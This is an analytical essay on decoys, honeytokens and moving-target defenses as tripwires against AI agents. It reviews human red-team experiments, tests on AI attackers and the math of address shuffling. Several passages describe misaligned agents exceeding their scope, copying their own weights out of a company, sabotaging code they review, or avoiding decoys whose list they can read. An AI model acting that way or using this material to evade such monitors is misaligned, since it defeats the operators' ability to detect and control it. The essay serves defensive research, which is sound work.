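# Can deliberately complex defenses serve as tripwires against misaligned AI agents?

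## What are decoys and moving-target defenses, and why might they catch an AI agent?

Cyber deception is the practice of placing decoys in a computer network so that intruders waste effort on them or reveal themselves. A decoy is a fake machine, file, account or service with no legitimate use. In a moving-target defense, the defender repeatedly changes real parts of the network, such as its addresses, software or layout, so that what an attacker has learned becomes outdated. Defenders developed both methods for use against people and simple attack programs. Researchers are now testing them on AI agents, meaning language models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line or web requests.

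AI agents can now carry out much of a network intrusion by themselves. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations and left 80 to 90% of the work to it. Organisations also give their own agents access to code, servers and data, so they have to consider the risk of a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its operators did not intend, whether or not it hides this. Decoys are an obvious candidate for a tripwire, which in the broad sense is anything that raises an alarm when an actor goes where it should not.

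In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on deploying decoys, which *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) describes as the agency's first. According to *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026), the guidance starts from the difficulty of spotting intruders who log in with real credentials and use the network's own tools. Such intruders look much like staff, and so would an organisation's own AI agent, which has real credentials and tools given to it by its operators from its first day.

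### Fake assets

A honeypot is a decoy machine or service that an intruder can interact with while the defender watches. A typical one shows a remote-login prompt to anyone who connects, then records the passwords they try and the commands they type. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypots and language models, describes a range from simulations to real systems. A simulation is quick to set up and fairly safe, but a skilled person will probably see through it. A real system is more convincing but takes more resources and carries more risk, because an intruder who gets full use of it may find a way to turn it against its owner.

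A honeytoken, also called a canary token, is a decoy piece of data that raises an alarm when someone reads or uses it. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) cites an example from earlier work, the "honeyword", which is a fake password that the defender stores alongside the real ones. A thief who cracks the stolen password file and tries a fake one reveals the theft. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit that runs government research centres, adds the condition that normal users do not see honeytokens. Honeytokens have one clear advantage over honeypots, which is that an intruder cannot test them without setting off the alarm. An intruder can probe a suspicious machine for signs that it is a simulation, but, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out, the only way to find out whether a password works is to try it.

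The best-known early case is Clifford Stoll's. An intruder broke into the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California in August 1986, and Stoll and his colleagues decided to watch him instead of shutting him out. His connections were too short for telephone technicians to trace him beyond a particular German city. The laboratory staff therefore wrote fake memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense programme. They made the files readable only by their owner and the system manager, and attached alarms. Stoll (1988) reports in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that the intruder found the files one day and spent more than an hour reading them, during which the technicians completed the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in the fake files.

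Security writers use the terms for decoys loosely. The American standard catalogue of security controls renamed its "Honeypots" entry "Decoys", as Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys* records, and some writers use "canary" for a whole machine meant to reveal a break-in early. Here, "decoy" covers all of them where the difference does not matter.

### Real assets that move

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a survey of moving-target defense, compares it to the shell game, in which a player must guess which of three cups hides a pea after the operator has shuffled them. The simplest version in a network is address shuffling, which means periodically remapping network addresses so that an attacker cannot reliably contact a system (Carroll, Crouse and colleagues, 2014, *Analysis of network address shuffling as a moving target defense*). If an intruder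 scans a network at nine o'clock and notes the payroll database's address, and the addresses change at ten, the intruder's notes will then lead to an empty address or another machine. Staff can still reach the database because their software looks up its current address.

Besides addresses, Cho and colleagues list port numbers, operating systems, virtual machines and the layout of a program's memory as things a defender can move. Whatever moves must have a very large number of possible values, or the attacker can guess the next one. Timing matters as much, and a defender may move things on a schedule, after an alert, or both. Long intervals give the attacker time to scan and break in between moves. Moving things very often uses resources and disturbs users even when nobody is attacking.

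Researchers disagree about how moving-target defense relates to decoys. Several earlier surveys treated deception as a branch of moving-target defense, while deception researchers tended to do the reverse. Cho and colleagues distinguish a decoy, which presents false information to create a false belief, from a moving target, which presents true information that soon expires. A set of decoys that the defender keeps redeploying is both. The distinction matters here because only a decoy is something nobody should ever touch. A payroll database still has real users wherever it moves, so contact with it doesn't prove misbehavior.

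Both techniques make a network more complicated on purpose, and the defender knows which machines are fake and where the database has gone. Many old networks have instead become complicated through neglect, with forgotten servers, accounts of people who left years ago, and connections that no one can explain. An intruder may well get lost in such a network, but so do the people who run it. A forgotten server also raises no alarm when someone logs in, and quite possibly offers a real way in. *6 Ideas for a Protean Information Security Architecture*, an essay on the subject, describes the aim as complicating the attacker's job asymmetrically, and notes that an environment that often changes is hard to manage as well as hard to attack. The asymmetry disappears if the staff lose track of their own decoys.

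### Why a touch is evidence

The case for using decoys as alarms is that legitimate users never touch a fake asset, so any touch is a strong signal (Ghifiardi). In an example from FDD (2021), a Washington research institute, defenders receive an alert about unusual activity on an account belonging to Smith, a real employee. It may be one of dozens of alerts that day, and someone has to decide whether to look into it and then whether the activity is innocent. The defenders also receive an alert about an account belonging to Jones, who does not exist. Any activity on that account points to a breach, so they can respond at once.

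A decoy's value as an alarm depends on keeping legitimate traffic away from it. To take some invented numbers, suppose one actor in a thousand on a network is an intruder, and an intruder touches a certain decoy half the time. If a legitimate actor touches it only once in 100,000 cases, a touch has about a 98% chance of coming from an intruder. If legitimate actors touch it once in a hundred cases, that chance drops to about 5%.

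Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect "near-zero false positives" from honeypots, meaning that actors doing legitimate work would almost never set them off. That expectation is reasonable for human staff who have no reason to search obscure parts of the network. It is less well founded when the legitimate users are AI agents, one of which took the bait in Ghifiardi's tests.

### Detecting, delaying, diverting, preventing

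People who say that a decoy "works" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

A decoy can detect an intruder, by revealing that it is present, or delay it, by taking up its time. Stoll's memos did both, but their main purpose was delay, because an alarm alone would not have found the telephone line. Bridges and colleagues describe another kind of delay, which can happen even if the attacker never touches a decoy. An attacker who suspects there are honeypots has a reason to check each machine before using a valuable technique on it. Disclosure, which means telling attackers that decoys may be present without saying which assets they are, would rely on that hesitation.

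Diverting an intruder means sending it somewhere harmless. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses lures and fake credentials on a website to identify AI attackers. Once the system has confirmed that a visitor is hostile, it answers all that visitor's later requests from an isolated copy of the site, and the visitor cannot return to the real one. Detection has to come first here because diverting the wrong visitor would cut off a customer.

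Prevention means keeping the intruder from reaching its goal at all. Defenders do this mostly by hardening the system, which means removing or closing real weaknesses rather than adding decoys. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment, because replacing a leaked password with a fake one both sets a trap and removes a leak. Ghifiardi tested the two changes separately on a small AI agent. Closing the leak was enough to stop the theft of records. The planted credential prevented no additional theft, but it identified the thief and allowed the system to cut off the thief's access.

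Cho and colleagues describe moving-target defense as mainly preventive, because an attacker cannot exploit a weakness it can no longer find. They give it a secondary role in detection. An intruder has to keep scanning as the system changes, which creates traffic the defender can notice. These scans are a weaker signal than contact with a decoy, since the defender must pick them out from other traffic.

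Detection is the effect that matters for a tripwire, but an alarm's value depends on how much time it leaves to act. An alert that arrives after an agent has copied the files comes too late to prevent the loss.

### How many decoys would an intruder hit?

Take a network of 100 assets, of which 10 are decoys that look just like the rest, and an intruder that picks assets at random without returning to any. The chance that its first pick is real is 90 in 100. If so, 89 of the remaining 99 are real, and so on. The chance of missing every decoy in six picks is therefore

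90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 × 85/95 ≈ 0.52,

which leaves a 48% chance of hitting at least one. With 20 picks the chance of a hit rises to about 90%. On average the first decoy turns up at around the ninth pick. Adding decoys helps a brief intruder's odds of being caught considerably: if 20 of the 100 assets are fake, six picks hit one about 75% of the time.

These figures are encouraging for such a small investment, but they assume that the intruder touches assets at random. That is roughly true of an intruder that explores widely because it doesn't know where anything is, but not of an agent with a definite goal and a working route to it. Ghifiardi makes this objection to the deception literature in general, which often assumes that the intruder explores. If an agent finds a real password in the second file it opens, and the password opens the database it wants, it has touched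 only three assets, none of them at random. The other 97 are irrelevant, so the proportion of decoys in the network indicates very little about the chance of an alarm.

Purposeful search can also favour the defender. Stoll's intruder searched file systems for words such as "nuclear" and "sdi", so he found the bogus memos about SDI, even though they were a tiny fraction of the laboratory's files and a random reader would almost certainly have missed them. The useful measure is therefore the share of an intruder's likely routes that pass through a decoy. Estimating that share requires guessing what the intruder wants, which was easy in 1986 because the staff had months of printouts showing the spy's search terms.

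### Whose agent is it?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues apply decoys to two situations. In the first, an outside attacker uses an AI agent to break into an organisation's systems. In the second, the organisation's own agent, deployed for something like IT administration or code review, goes beyond the scope of its work. It might do so because it made an error, such as misreading an instruction, because someone hijacked it (an outsider feeding it malicious text or an insider changing its settings), or because it is misaligned. A decoy outside every agent's scope would raise the same alarm in all these cases, so investigators would know where an agent crossed a boundary but would have to work out why.

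Their example for an AI company is a file that looks like model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out of the company to run beyond the company's control, and a fake set could trigger an alarm when anyone reads, edits or moves it. They also describe a more speculative case, in which agents already operate outside anyone's control and need computing power or money to continue. Such an agent would be an outside attacker like any other when it entered another network.

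An outsider starts with no rights in the network, so most of what it does there is illegitimate and the defender has many places to catch it. The organisation's own agent, however, has an account, permissions and work to do all day, so much of its activity is legitimate. If it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, only decoys inside the sandbox or on its edge can catch it. An agent that does harm using only the access it already has, for example by quietly weakening code it was asked to review, may never encounter a decoy. An agent that helps administer the network may also have read or written the list of decoys.

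Most of the evidence concerns outside attackers. Ghifiardi's experiments and those in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* both give the AI agent the task of breaking in, while Mittelsteadt and colleagues discuss the internal use of decoys mostly as a possibility. Even for outside attackers, evidence from live networks is limited. Bridges and colleagues found that honeypots on the open internet mostly collect crude automated traffic, which provides little evidence of how a capable adversary would behave.

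## What did decoys do to human attackers in controlled experiments?

In a laboratory, researchers can hire skilled people, give each of them the same network and change only whether it contains decoys. They have no such control over whoever turns up at a honeypot on the internet. The largest experiment of this kind is the Tularosa study, in which more than 130 professional penetration testers attacked a test network. (Organisations pay penetration testers, or "red teamers", to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.)

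The study grew out of pilots at the US National Security Agency, which *Friend or Faux* (Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade, 2017) describes. Red teamers attacked a working network while observers encouraged them to think aloud. The red teamers spent more time on decoys than on real machines and said they were confused about which were which. The doctoral thesis *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) quotes a tester who did not know about the decoys. When a reliable exploit had just failed, the tester said, "I might have done something dumb."

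The pilots are weak evidence because they involved few people and lacked a baseline. One round had unannounced decoys, one had announced decoys, and one had an announcement but no decoys, so no round tested how people behave with neither decoys nor an announcement. The thesis also seems to describe one red team that was uninformed at first and informed later. If so, some of the change in its behavior may have been due to learning.

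### The Tularosa set-up

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that fixes most of these problems. Each tester worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For about half the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered network scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every login and exploit against them failed. The researchers also gave about half the testers a written notice: "There may be deception on the network." Combining the two conditions produced four groups, including a control group with no decoys and no notice.

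The researchers told the testers to act as a hacking group that already had a foothold in a company. The testers had to learn as much as possible "without compromising future network operations", a hint to avoid detection. The researchers didn't hide a file for them to capture, because they thought a prize would change how people behaved, so success had no single definition. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, inferred it for 123 of the testers from keystrokes, screen recordings, network traffic and the testers' own reports.

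### Less progress in the time available

The table gives some of the first day's results. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had deliberately left several machines open to it.

| Measure | No decoys, no notice (35 people) | No decoys, notice (28) | Decoys, no notice (30) | Decoys and notice (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful exploits reported, mean | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
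| EternalBlue attempts detected against real machines, mean | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen, total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages on screen, total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
| People who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files copied, total | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

Testers who faced decoys reported fewer successful exploits than those who did not (p = 0.011, meaning a gap this large would occur by chance about once in ninety such experiments if decoys made no difference). They sent less traffic to real machines (0.24 gigabytes on average, compared with 0.32) and typed fewer commands that named a real machine (23, compared with 32). Of the commands that contained an address, 52% contained a decoy's address. Six of the 60 people with decoys copied valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 without. The difference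 in file copying narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call it significant in their discussion.

All of this happened within one working day, so time spent on a decoy left less time for real machines. The results are good evidence that decoys delay attackers, but they can't show whether the same testers would have taken the same files by the end of the week.

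Faking the results of attackers' commands also slowed them down. For *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues (2020) recruited 59 computer specialists from one company and told them they were evaluating a training course. After a 90-minute video, the participants had two and a half hours to find a machine running industrial control software and send out a list of its running programs. For 29 of them, a tool called Moonraker intercepted certain commands and returned false results. It added two nonexistent machines to the list of targets, copied a different file from the one the participant had chosen, ran a scheduled job five minutes late and corrupted the results file on its way back.

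In the control group, 63% completed the task. The statistics in the paper imply that only around nine of the 29 deceived participants did. The deceived participants who finished took 106 minutes on average, against 76 in the control group, after the researchers subtracted the five-minute delay. Another seven deceived participants reached the last step and sent something out without completing the task, and may have thought they had succeeded. However, Moonraker interfered with work on real machines, which an ordinary decoy cannot do. The experiment is therefore better evidence for deception in general than for scattering fake assets around a network.

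Both papers contain statistical slips. Shade and colleagues report that deceived participants' commands succeeded less often, 55% of the time against 67%, and give p = 0.013, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.17. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report that fewer testers tried to use a stolen administrator account in the group with decoys and a notice than in the control group. They give p = 0.0034, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.03. They also ran many comparisons and, for lack of space, left out the pairwise ones that were not significant, so a reader can't tell how many of the reported ones are flukes. I would put little weight on any single p-value. The general finding that decoys slowed the testers is safer, because keystrokes, traffic and self-reports all support it, although these measures come from the same people.

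### Early alarms

All 60 testers who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting any successful exploit of a real machine, which is the most encouraging result for a tripwire. The first alarm came after an average of about 21 minutes in the group without the notice and about 12 minutes in the group with it.

The set-up made setting off an alarm almost inevitable. Half the addresses belonged to decoys, and a single packet of data sent to one set off the most sensitive alarm. An intruder who picked six machines at random would avoid every decoy only about once in 75 tries, and one who scanned the whole network would reach them all. The testers scanned because they did not know where anything was. An intruder who already knew a route to its goal would not need to scan.

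The test network also had no staff, so nobody could set off a false alarm. Ferguson-Walter concedes that a legitimate user on a real network might reach a decoy by mistyping an address, but expects that they wouldn't then try a series of passwords. A defender could therefore ignore stray packets and respond only to login attempts. In the Tularosa study, that stricter rule would have caught 33 of the 60 testers. The decoys also had an intermediate alarm for repeated packets to a single machine, and a practical threshold would probably be close to that level.

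Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that only one tester correctly identified any of the decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys.

### What the notice changed

The notice alone, on a network without decoys, had no statistically significant effect. People who received it reported fewer successes than the control group (4.8 against 8.4), but they tried EternalBlue on real machines just as often. Some blamed decoys that weren't there. One wrote that the network was "filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on false trails. The researchers suspect their network was too tidy for the notice to work properly. A real network has many odd faults that a suspicious intruder can mistake for traps, and the pilots, which ran on a real network, had suggested a stronger effect. With only 28 people in this group, the experiment could easily have missed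 a moderate effect.

When decoys were present, testers who had read the notice reached their first decoy sooner than those who hadn't, and aimed exploits at twice as many decoys (3.4 on average against 1.7). But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the group without the notice. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning made people look for the deception. "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception," one tester reported. In the pilots, the researchers specifically told people to expect decoys, and that warning slowed their first moves instead, so the wording may matter a good deal.

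The paper's main conclusion is that decoys and disclosure together had the largest effect. The averages mostly support this, since the group with both had the fewest reported exploits, EternalBlue attempts and stolen files. But much of the statistical support comes from comparing that group with the control group, which shows that the combination has an effect but not how much disclosure adds. The direct comparisons between the two groups with decoys mostly concern which alarms they set off, and these are hard to interpret. Fewer login attempts on decoys could mean that people had made less progress, or that they had become more careful around suspicious machines.

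Good evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that the decoys still had some use when people were told about them. Many researchers had assumed instead that deception works only while it stays secret.

### Which bait people take

The Tularosa decoys were all machines. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of bait, using a questionnaire instead of a network. Its participants were 47 people, 35 of them security professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions. They saw text snapshots of the kind an intruder sees, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. The researchers had put 25 kinds of trap in some snapshots and real weaknesses in others. Participants marked which lines they would try to exploit and which they would avoid as traps.

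People fell for the trap in 37% of their answers to snapshots with traps and recognised it in 15%. They found the real weakness in 44% of the snapshots that had one, but they also marked something as exploitable in 44% of the snapshots that had neither a trap nor a weakness. There was no penalty for marking, and some participants said that they had "better mark too much than too little". The 37% is therefore useful for comparing one bait with another, but a poor estimate of how often a real intruder would touch a decoy.

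The comparisons suggest that decoys work better when they look unremarkable. A file called "passwords.txt" tempted people in 46% of answers, but they marked it as a trap in 49%. A backup archive tempted them in 61% and aroused less suspicion. People also saw traps where there were none. One of the two lines most often marked as a trap was a penguin joke that the operators of a real website had put in their server's replies.

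Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested whether traps draw attention away from real weaknesses. They showed participants the same snapshot with and without a trap. Across five kinds of trap and 216 pairs of answers, participants marked the real weakness 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it, a fall of 22%. Only two of the five traps, both fake entries in a web server's reply, had a significant effect on their own.

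Defenders can disguise real machines as decoys as well as making decoys look real. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) tested this "two-sided deception" on 48 people in a simulated hacking game. The network had 40 machines, half of them honeypots. Players gained up to 100 points for stealing from a real machine and lost up to 100 for stealing from a honeypot. Fourteen players faced honeypots with their usual telltale features, 13 faced disguised honeypots, and 21 faced disguised honeypots along with real machines made to resemble honeypots.

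Disguising the honeypots raised their share of the attacks, but also disguising the real machines made no significant further difference. The three groups did not differ significantly in successful attacks on honeypots or in final scores, and players spent about as long on honeypots as on real machines. Differences in how often players stole data from honeypots were just short of statistically significant (p = 0.053).

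Even the one positive result may be due more to the success rates built into the game than to the disguises fooling players. Exploits always worked on undisguised honeypots but only 40% of the time on disguised ones. They worked on undisguised real machines 40% of the time and on disguised ones 80% of the time. A player who picked machines at random and retried each until the exploit worked would direct 29% of all attempts at honeypots with no disguises, 50% with only the honeypots disguised and 67% with both types disguised, without being fooled. Honeypots' share of successful attacks would stay the same, which is consistent with what Aggarwal and colleagues found.

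### Paid volunteers with a day to spare

Of these groups, the Tularosa testers were the most like real intruders. They averaged almost eight years in security and about four in network penetration. Most of the Moonraker participants (73%) had no red-team experience, and more than a third of the control group could not finish the task even without deception. Aggarwal and colleagues recruited partly through university mailing lists and an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and admitted anyone who passed a short quiz.

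Even the professionals worked under unusual conditions. More than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer, and many normally work in teams. Here they worked alone for a day, without proprietary tools, and nobody responded to the alarms they set off. A real intruder who could lose access after one mistake would have more reason to be careful, and might touch fewer decoys or spend much more time checking each machine. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

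The decoys were also basic. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues note that commercial products already offered decoys that let an intruder log in and look around, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what decoys can do. That seems fair for attackers meeting such decoys for the first time, but it is less clear for those who have met them before. On the second day, the researchers removed the decoys from the groups that had faced them and gave decoys to the original control group. No tester faced decoys on both days, so the study cannot show how quickly the effect wears off with practice.

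### Human weakness or missing information?

The researchers attribute much of this behavior to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgment. Testers who blamed themselves for a failed exploit showed confirmation bias, because they assumed the machine was real and interpreted the failure to fit. Those who kept returning to a hopeless target were committing the sunk cost fallacy. When Ferguson-Walter had the testers' written reports coded for such biases, the control group had the fewest and the group with both decoys and the notice had the most.

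In the pilots, one team that knew about the decoys came across a real machine with a valid user account and decided it was an impressive fake. Ferguson-Walter calls this anchoring, or relying too heavily on one early piece of information. The thesis also reports many instances of red teamers growing more certain during the day that a system was fake, although they had learned nothing new about it.

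In other cases, a tester who retries a failed exploit may be judging the odds correctly, because exploits often fail against real machines too, due to a faulty tool, a mistaken scan or some other defense. Testers who faced decoys without the notice saw almost three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group. Confirmation bias could explain that pattern, but so could the fact that a decoy and a well-defended machine looked the same to the testers.

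Frustration is a weak explanation. Neither the Tularosa testers on their first day nor the Moonraker participants reported significantly more frustration when they faced deception. Both groups reported more confusion, but they may have been accurately reporting that they lacked information.

The distinction matters for predicting how decoys will affect software. Self-blame, curiosity about a rumored trap and reluctance to abandon a day's work are human habits. The distraction that Kahlhofer and colleagues measured is probably one too, because the real weakness was still visible on the screen to anyone who read every line. AI models learned from human writing and may have picked up some of these habits, but only testing the models can establish that. Time pressure is only partly specific to humans. A program may also have a limited budget, but it can check an extra fifty machines far faster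 than a person working by hand.

If a decoy and a real machine give the same answer to a scan, no attacker, however calm or patient, can tell them apart from that scan alone. The attacker has to interact further, which can set off an alarm. The false replies in the Moonraker experiment also work on any program that trusts the output of its commands.

The list of targets in that experiment had four machines, and the first and last were decoys. Because the list did not reveal which machines were fake, an attacker choosing at random would have started with a decoy half the time. Among the human participants, 97% started with the first or last machine. Comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how much the decoys' concealment and their placement each contributed.

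## How much does moving-target defense slow an attacker, and at what price?

Decoys waste an attacker's time only until the attacker works out which machines are real. Moving-target defense keeps changing the real machines, so its benefit depends on how fast the defender changes them compared with how fast the attacker can learn and act.

### What can move

The easiest things to change are a machine's network address and the port numbers of its services (a port number identifies which program should receive a message). Neither change removes any weakness in the machine itself.

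A defender can also change the software itself. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes producing many variants of a program that do the same work but differ internally, so that an exploit written for one fails on the others. A defender can also switch a machine to another operating system, or move a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to different hardware. Replacing a virtual machine with a clean copy may remove an intruder already inside it, which a new address cannot do.

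The most widespread moving-target defense is memory layout randomization, which all the major operating systems use. Each time a program starts, the operating system places its parts at unpredictable positions in memory. An exploit that relies on a fixed position will usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Cho and colleagues cite a survey by Farris and Cybenko that reached 120 security experts and covered 39 techniques. Randomizing memory layouts or processor instructions ranked best on cost and effectiveness, and randomizing networks ranked worst. The survey measured effectiveness only by the extra work for the attacker, but the low ranking of network randomization is a useful warning because so much of the research concerns networks.

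A moving-target defense has to change unpredictably, because an attacker with enough time will learn any fixed pattern and plan around it (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*).

### One server among 256 addresses

*FRVM* (Sharma, Kim and colleagues, 2018) derives the chance that an attacker finds a server whose address keeps changing. If the server instead stays at one of 256 possible addresses, an attacker that probes one address at a time can rule out each address it has tried, so *k* probes find the server with probability *k*/256. That is 50% for 128 probes and 100% for 256.

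Now suppose the server jumps to a random address after every probe. The attacker can no longer cross anything off, because the server may have moved to an address that was empty a moment ago. Each probe has a 1 in 256 chance of success, and the chance of at least one hit in *k* probes is

1 − (255/256)^*k*,

which is about 39% for 128 probes and 63% for 256. A larger address space hardly changes the second figure. An attacker that makes as many probes as there are addresses will still find the server about 63% of the time.

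Random movement raises the average number of probes needed from 128.5 to 256. This at most doubles the search, and an attacker can cancel the gain by scanning twice as fast. The gain is smaller if the server moves less often. If it moves after every 64 probes, an attacker finds it within 256 probes 68% of the time. An attacker who can scan all 256 addresses between two moves always finds it.

An attacker who scans only 10% of the addresses would succeed 10% of the time if nothing moved, and Sharma and colleagues calculate that their system lowers this to 9.5%. They describe the benefit more generously, concluding that the system protects at least 90.5% of machines from discovery, but almost all of that protection comes from the attacker stopping early.

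Moving machines to new addresses helps even less when several of them are vulnerable. With ten vulnerable machines among the 256 addresses, an attacker who sends 26 probes has a 66% chance of finding at least one if they stay put and a 65% chance if they all move after every probe. Carroll and colleagues concluded from similar models that shuffling is an acceptable defense when a large address space contains only a few vulnerable machines, and that it burdens legitimate users.

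A defender who can see an attacker's scans may do better than one who moves addresses at random. In *LLM* ("LSTM Look-ahead Moving Target Defense"), Li (2026) trained a neural network to predict which addresses an attacker will scan next, and reports better security and lower overhead than a baseline method. That advantage depends on the attacker scanning predictably.

### Larger address spaces, and attackers who need not search

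IPv6, the newer internet address system, gives defenders far more addresses to move among than IPv4. *Chhoyhopper* (2021) notes that tools can scan the entire IPv4 internet in minutes. It describes a server that hops among 2^64 IPv6 addresses, about 18 billion billion. An attacker who scans 200 million addresses a second would need about 3,000 years on average to find the server, and would then have at most two minutes to exploit it.

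Most of this protection comes from the size of the address space. A server that never moved would still take about 1,500 years to find. Movement helps when an attacker learns the address in some other way, such as from a log file, because the address soon stops working.

An intruder who already controls a staff computer may not need to search for a server's address. In the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, a computer that asks for a server by name receives the server's current temporary address. An intruder on that computer could ask in the same way, and so could an organisation's own AI agent, which needs working connections to do its job. Address shuffling therefore mainly hinders outsiders who have to search for addresses, and does little against a misaligned agent that uses access it already has.

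### An experiment with moving routes

In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that changes the routes traffic takes through a network. They emulated a small company network with a public web server, an internal application server, a database and a staff computer, plus a machine for the attacker. Four switches connected these machines, and a central controller set where they forwarded traffic. Every 10, 20 or 30 seconds, the controller chose a random route between the machines that were communicating. For comparison, the researchers also ran the network with fixed routes.

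The attackers followed one of three predefined plans to steal data from the database. One began by exploiting a flaw in the web server, one used the web server to make requests on the attacker's behalf, and one began with stolen credentials. The attackers knew the network had some changing defense but did not know the layout or the schedule of changes. The ranges in the table cover the three plans.

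| Measure | Fixed routes | New routes every 30 s | Every 20 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, calculated | 100% | 54–73% | 36–60% | 4–20% |
| Time to complete the attack, calculated | 43–63 s | 63–90 s | 75–109 s | 160–311 s |
| Time to copy out the data | 2.5 s | 7.0–8.2 s | 9.4–11.0 s | 12.7–14.8 s |
| Controller's processor use | 7.6% | 11.2% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Delay, attacker to web server | 5.20 ms | 7.32 ms | 7.89 ms | 9.13 ms |
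| Delay, web server to application server | 1.92 ms | 3.78 ms | 4.08 ms | 4.72 ms |
| Delay, application server to database | 0.69 ms | 0.24 ms | 0.26 ms | 0.30 ms |

Farhad and colleagues used a formula, not a count of successful attacks, to calculate that attack success falls from 100% to between 4% and 20%. They assumed that an attacker needs three seconds to scan and five to exploit what it finds, and that a change of route in between makes the scan useless. If the routes change every *T* seconds, a scan stays valid with probability (*T* − 8)/*T*, which is 20% when *T* is 10 and 73% when *T* is 30. An attack that has to pass two such stages succeeds with the square of that probability, which is 4% when *T* is 10 and 54% when *T* is 30.

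A change of route may not make a scan useless. The servers kept their addresses, and legitimate traffic continued without interruption in all ten runs. An attacker sending traffic to the same address would presumably get through too, though somewhat more slowly. The study doesn't report how often a change of route made an attack fail.

The success rate is also based on only one attempt at each stage, while the completion time includes repeated scans until the attacker succeeds. The completion time is probably the fairer summary, because an attacker that can keep trying will eventually get through. The defense's fastest setting raises it from about one minute to between three and five minutes.

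Copying out the data took about three times as long when routes changed every 30 seconds, but the differences between the three settings are harder to trust. On all three links, changing routes every 10 seconds instead of every 30 multiplies the delay by about 1.25 and the scan times in the first attack plan by 1.02. Ratios from separate measurements would normally vary more from link to link, so the researchers may have scaled some of the figures from a single setting.

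### How a doubled delay becomes a 5% cost

Farhad and colleagues measure overhead with eight ratios between the moving network and the fixed one. The geometric mean of these ratios (the eighth root of their product) is 1.049, which they describe as an overhead of 4.9%. With new routes every 30 seconds, the controller's processor load was 1.49 times its normal level and its memory use 1.47 times. The delay between the web server and the application server was 1.97 times its normal level.

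These increases almost disappear from the score because other figures improved. The delay between the application server and the database fell to 35% of its normal level, and every link carried more data per second. In a geometric mean, halving the delay on one link exactly cancels doubling it on another, but this doesn't help someone whose work depends on the slower link. The improvements may not be due to movement. Farhad and colleagues attribute them to more direct forwarding rules that bypass a switch, which a defender could presumably also install in a fixed network.

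The researchers also apply the same overhead score, 1.049, to all three settings, although its components match the figures for the slowest, 30-second setting. The figures for the fastest, 10-second setting give a score of about 1.23, with processor load at 1.97 times its normal level and the delay between the web and application servers at 2.46 times. Correcting this lowers the 10-second setting's ratio of security benefit to overhead from 3.76 to about 3.2 in the first attack plan, but that setting still comes out best.

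The overhead was small in absolute terms. No link gained more than 4 milliseconds of delay, and the controller never used more than 15% of its processor. But the network had only five machines, and Farhad and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one may put more load on the controller.

Other kinds of moving-target defense have different drawbacks. According to Li, current address-shuffling methods need large blocks of unused addresses and adapt poorly to different network layouts. Farhad and colleagues cite an earlier system that periodically replaced its virtual machines and interrupted service for about 11 seconds each time. Alavizadeh, Aref and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating the Security and Economic Effects of Moving Target Defense Techniques* that shuffling does not improve a system's reliability and may reduce it, and that running several operating systems means paying for more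 licences. Decoys also cost money to run, but they do not interfere with real traffic in these ways.

### Mostly models and test networks

Few researchers have measured how much load moving-target defense puts on a network. Farhad and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies of networks that use it. All discussed the load on the controller, but none reported the controller's processor or memory use. Only three gave figures for throughput, the amount of data a network carries per second. Seven gave figures for attack success and four for the time an attack took. The studies used different networks, attackers and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare.

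Most of these studies used emulated networks, in which real software runs on simulated connections. Other researchers treat movement as a game between attacker and defender and use game theory or machine learning to decide when to move. They commonly test their methods in simulations, where the attacker follows rules the researchers wrote.

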